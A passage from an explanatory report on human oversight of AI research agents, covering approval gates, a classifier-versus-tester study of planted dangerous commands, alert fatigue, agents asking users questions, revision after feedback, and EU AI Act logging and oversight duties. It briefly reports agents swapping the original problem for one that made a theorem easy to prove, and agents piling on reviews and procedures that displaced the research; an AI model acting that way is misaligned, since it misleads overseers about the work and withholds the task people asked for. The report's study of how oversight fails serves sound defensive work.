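| Sending data out | A customer's details reach a stranger | No | Approve the exact data and recipient |
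| Acting on an answer | A shop keeps selling a dangerous toy | Sometimes | Check the key sources before acting |

An action can belong to more than one row. A page request can carry private data out, so an agent with customers' complaints in its context should open web pages less freely than one without them. A public address can also lead to information that isn't public, as the Medicare case showed.

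Requiring human approval for every action would overwhelm the retailer. Its 10,000 daily runs, at 40 actions each, would produce 400,000 requests, and reviewing each for ten seconds would take 1,111 hours. Anthropic's study of agents in use, summarised by Blockchain News, classed only 0.8% of actions as irreversible. At that rate, the retailer would have 3,200 irreversible actions a day, and reviewing each for a minute would take 53 hours. To reduce this load, a rule could approve routine transfers, such as a product number sent to the safety register, and leave people to decide on the rest.

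The 0.8% figure may not apply to a search agent. Anthropic analysed its customers' tool calls one at a time because it could not reconstruct how they fitted into longer runs. An action that looks harmless alone can do damage as part of a sequence, as in the earlier mailbox example.

### Approval, correction and review

A person can intervene before an action, during the research or after it.

| | Approval before each action | Correction during the run | Review afterwards |
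|---|---|---|---|
| Can prevent | A harmful action | More searching in the wrong direction | Use of a wrong answer |
| Can't prevent | An error that no single action reveals | Harm from earlier actions | A leak or break-in during the run |
| Main cost | Constant interruptions | Someone has to be available | Reading time and rework |

#### Approving too readily

Approval helps only if people notice what is wrong with a request. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would use the classifier by default. Anthropic had compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each programming session, the researchers replaced a routine permission request with one for a dangerous command.

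Hyrax reports that the testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same set. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, whereas the classifier's rate did not fall.

The company was studying its own product, and a paid tester may care less about the files at risk than their owner would. The study is still much stronger evidence than another figure Hyrax reports, that users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use. A high approval rate shows carelessness only if people approve requests they should have refused, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless.

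Adding a person behind the classifier would help little under these conditions. If the person and the classifier missed commands independently, detection would rise only from 89% to 90.5%. The gain could be larger if people noticed the kinds of command that the classifier misses, or smaller if they missed the same ones.

Users reject 39% of plans, a far higher rate than for single actions. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and approve other requests without much scrutiny. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one because they prefer a different approach, not because they see a danger. Reviewing plans still has a practical advantage for research, because one decision can redirect many later searches.

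People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, that share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The figures don't show whether this catches more mistakes, and experienced users may interrupt more partly because their tasks are harder or because they haven't approved the actions beforehand.

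#### Questions during research

In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a deep research agent gains by consulting the user. They took 100 research requests, each paired with a finished report, and shortened the requests so that they left out some of what the user wanted. GPT-5.1 played the user. It could read the finished report but was instructed to answer the agent's questions with general guidance rather than reveal the text. The agent could ask once while planning, up to three times while searching and once before writing.

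Seven models did every task with and without questions. Feng and colleagues scored each result from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the finished report. Questions raised the average score by 6.4 points, with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 7.8. The score rose in 521 of the 700 comparisons (74.4%) and fell in 139 (19.9%). The interval doesn't account for differences between repeated runs, so some of the 139 drops may be due to chance rather than the questions.

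Models that asked more often did not always gain more. Grok-4.1-Fast gained 8.0 points with an average of 1.1 exchanges per report, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 6.4 points with 3.4. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking questions raised the score by 5.0 points and the estimated cost of a report from $0.99 to $2.22.

In a test on 30 tasks, Feng and colleagues let two of the models ask questions at only one stage. Both improved most when they asked during planning, even though the search stage allowed three times as many questions. Asking only during planning raised Llama-4-Maverick's score by 8.8 points, compared with 9.7 when it could ask at every stage. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gains were 2.1 and 4.7 points. An agent that can interrupt the user only once should probably do so during planning, after a quick first search if the request is ambiguous.

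The simulated user's answers reflected an unusually clear idea of the desired report. In a small check, two people answered the questions on ten tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 71.3 to 76.8, compared with 78.4 with the simulated user. The scores also measure agreement with one possible report, not whether its claims are true. A user can tell the agent to focus on European toys without noticing that it has misread a European recall notice.

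People may also need to step in without being asked. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (October 2026), a case study of agents doing research on chip-design software, describes 16 selected interventions in one project. Four cut back reviews or procedures that had begun to displace the research. In another project, the researchers stopped agents from replacing the original problem with one that made the theorem easy to prove. Both kinds of correction kept the agents on the task without supplying a solution. A technical suggestion from the researchers did not improve the result, so human advice during a run also needs testing.

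#### Feedback on a finished draft

In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents redo a report after a review. They gave three models 50 research tasks and graded each report against criteria written by experts. A model then checked which criteria the report had met and missed, and wrote advice about the research itself, such as using a company's quarterly filings instead of annual totals. The agent received the advice and its old report, then researched and wrote the report again. For comparison, each agent also revised its first draft without outside advice.

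| Model | First draft | Revised without advice | Revised with advice | Second revision with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

One round of advice raised scores by 8 to 15 points. Without it, the agents did more research but hardly improved, because they stopped meeting almost as many criteria as they began to meet. The advice was based on the same criteria used for scoring, so these gains are probably larger than an ordinary reviewer could produce.

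A second round of revision was less reliable because the agents rewrote the whole report each time. In the second revision, GPT-4.1 kept 27% of its cited links and failed 24% of the criteria it had met before. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 54% of its links and failed 9% of the criteria it had met. In one financial task, GPT-4.1's first revision recovered some missing figures but changed a correct net income figure to a wrong one, and the score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

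A reviewer who asks for one correction therefore has to check the rest of the new draft too. A program can reduce this work by showing every change or locking the approved sections.

### Whether oversight becomes nominal

Critics can argue from these numbers that human oversight becomes a formality when there are too many alerts. A reviewer who opens 585 alerts a day and finds that 85% are false will learn to expect false alarms and clear the queue quickly. If reviewers recognise only half of the real alerts, they stop 45 of the 100 bad runs, although the monitor detected 90. The company can still show that a person checked every alert, and that person may be blamed for an error they had little chance of catching. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one commentator complains that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI.

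Defenders can reply that this is a case against asking people to approve everything, and that people should make fewer decisions with better information. A reviewer can consider 20 requests to send data out much more carefully than 2,000 requests to open a page. People can also decide which tools the agent has, when an alert should stop a run, and whether to shut the system down. The number of these decisions doesn't grow with every run.

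The experiment with dangerous commands partly undermines this reply. Even early in a session, testers blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain most of their misses. Sending people fewer requests may not help unless each request also makes the danger clear. For example, "Send Anna Smith's home address to an unknown site?" is easier to judge than "Allow web request?" The reviewer also needs enough time and knowledge to refuse.

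A company can also limit the number of runs to what its reviewers can handle. Three people who each review alerts for six hours a day can together check 180 alerts, which is about what the original monitor produces from 3,100 runs. If they miss most planted errors even at that volume, the system is overseen in name only, and the company needs to redesign the requests, improve the monitor or remove the tool that creates the risk.

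### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's duties on logging and human oversight apply to a search agent only if its use is high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the fields covered. The duties would probably apply to an agent that researches job applicants to help an employer choose between them, but normally not to one that answers questions about toy recalls. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from its duties on users, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

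The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment also clarifies a grace period for existing systems, so the owner of an older agent should check whether it qualifies.

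Three articles matter most for monitoring, and the European Commission publishes them on its website.

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The full text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces, requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system after its release and monitor its operation.
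- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, in proportion to its risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.
- Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

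Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate for human reviewers. In the command experiment, a short warning about automation bias might not have improved the testers' 13.6% by much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this bias in the Act. A company that wants evidence of effective oversight could keep the results of its planted-error tests with its training records.

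Logs of the agent's actions may not be enough either. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which a record of inputs, outputs and tool calls doesn't capture. This is a proposed reading of the law and isn't settled. Following it at an approval gate would mean recording what the reviewer saw, how long they had, what they decided and whether the agent then did what they approved.
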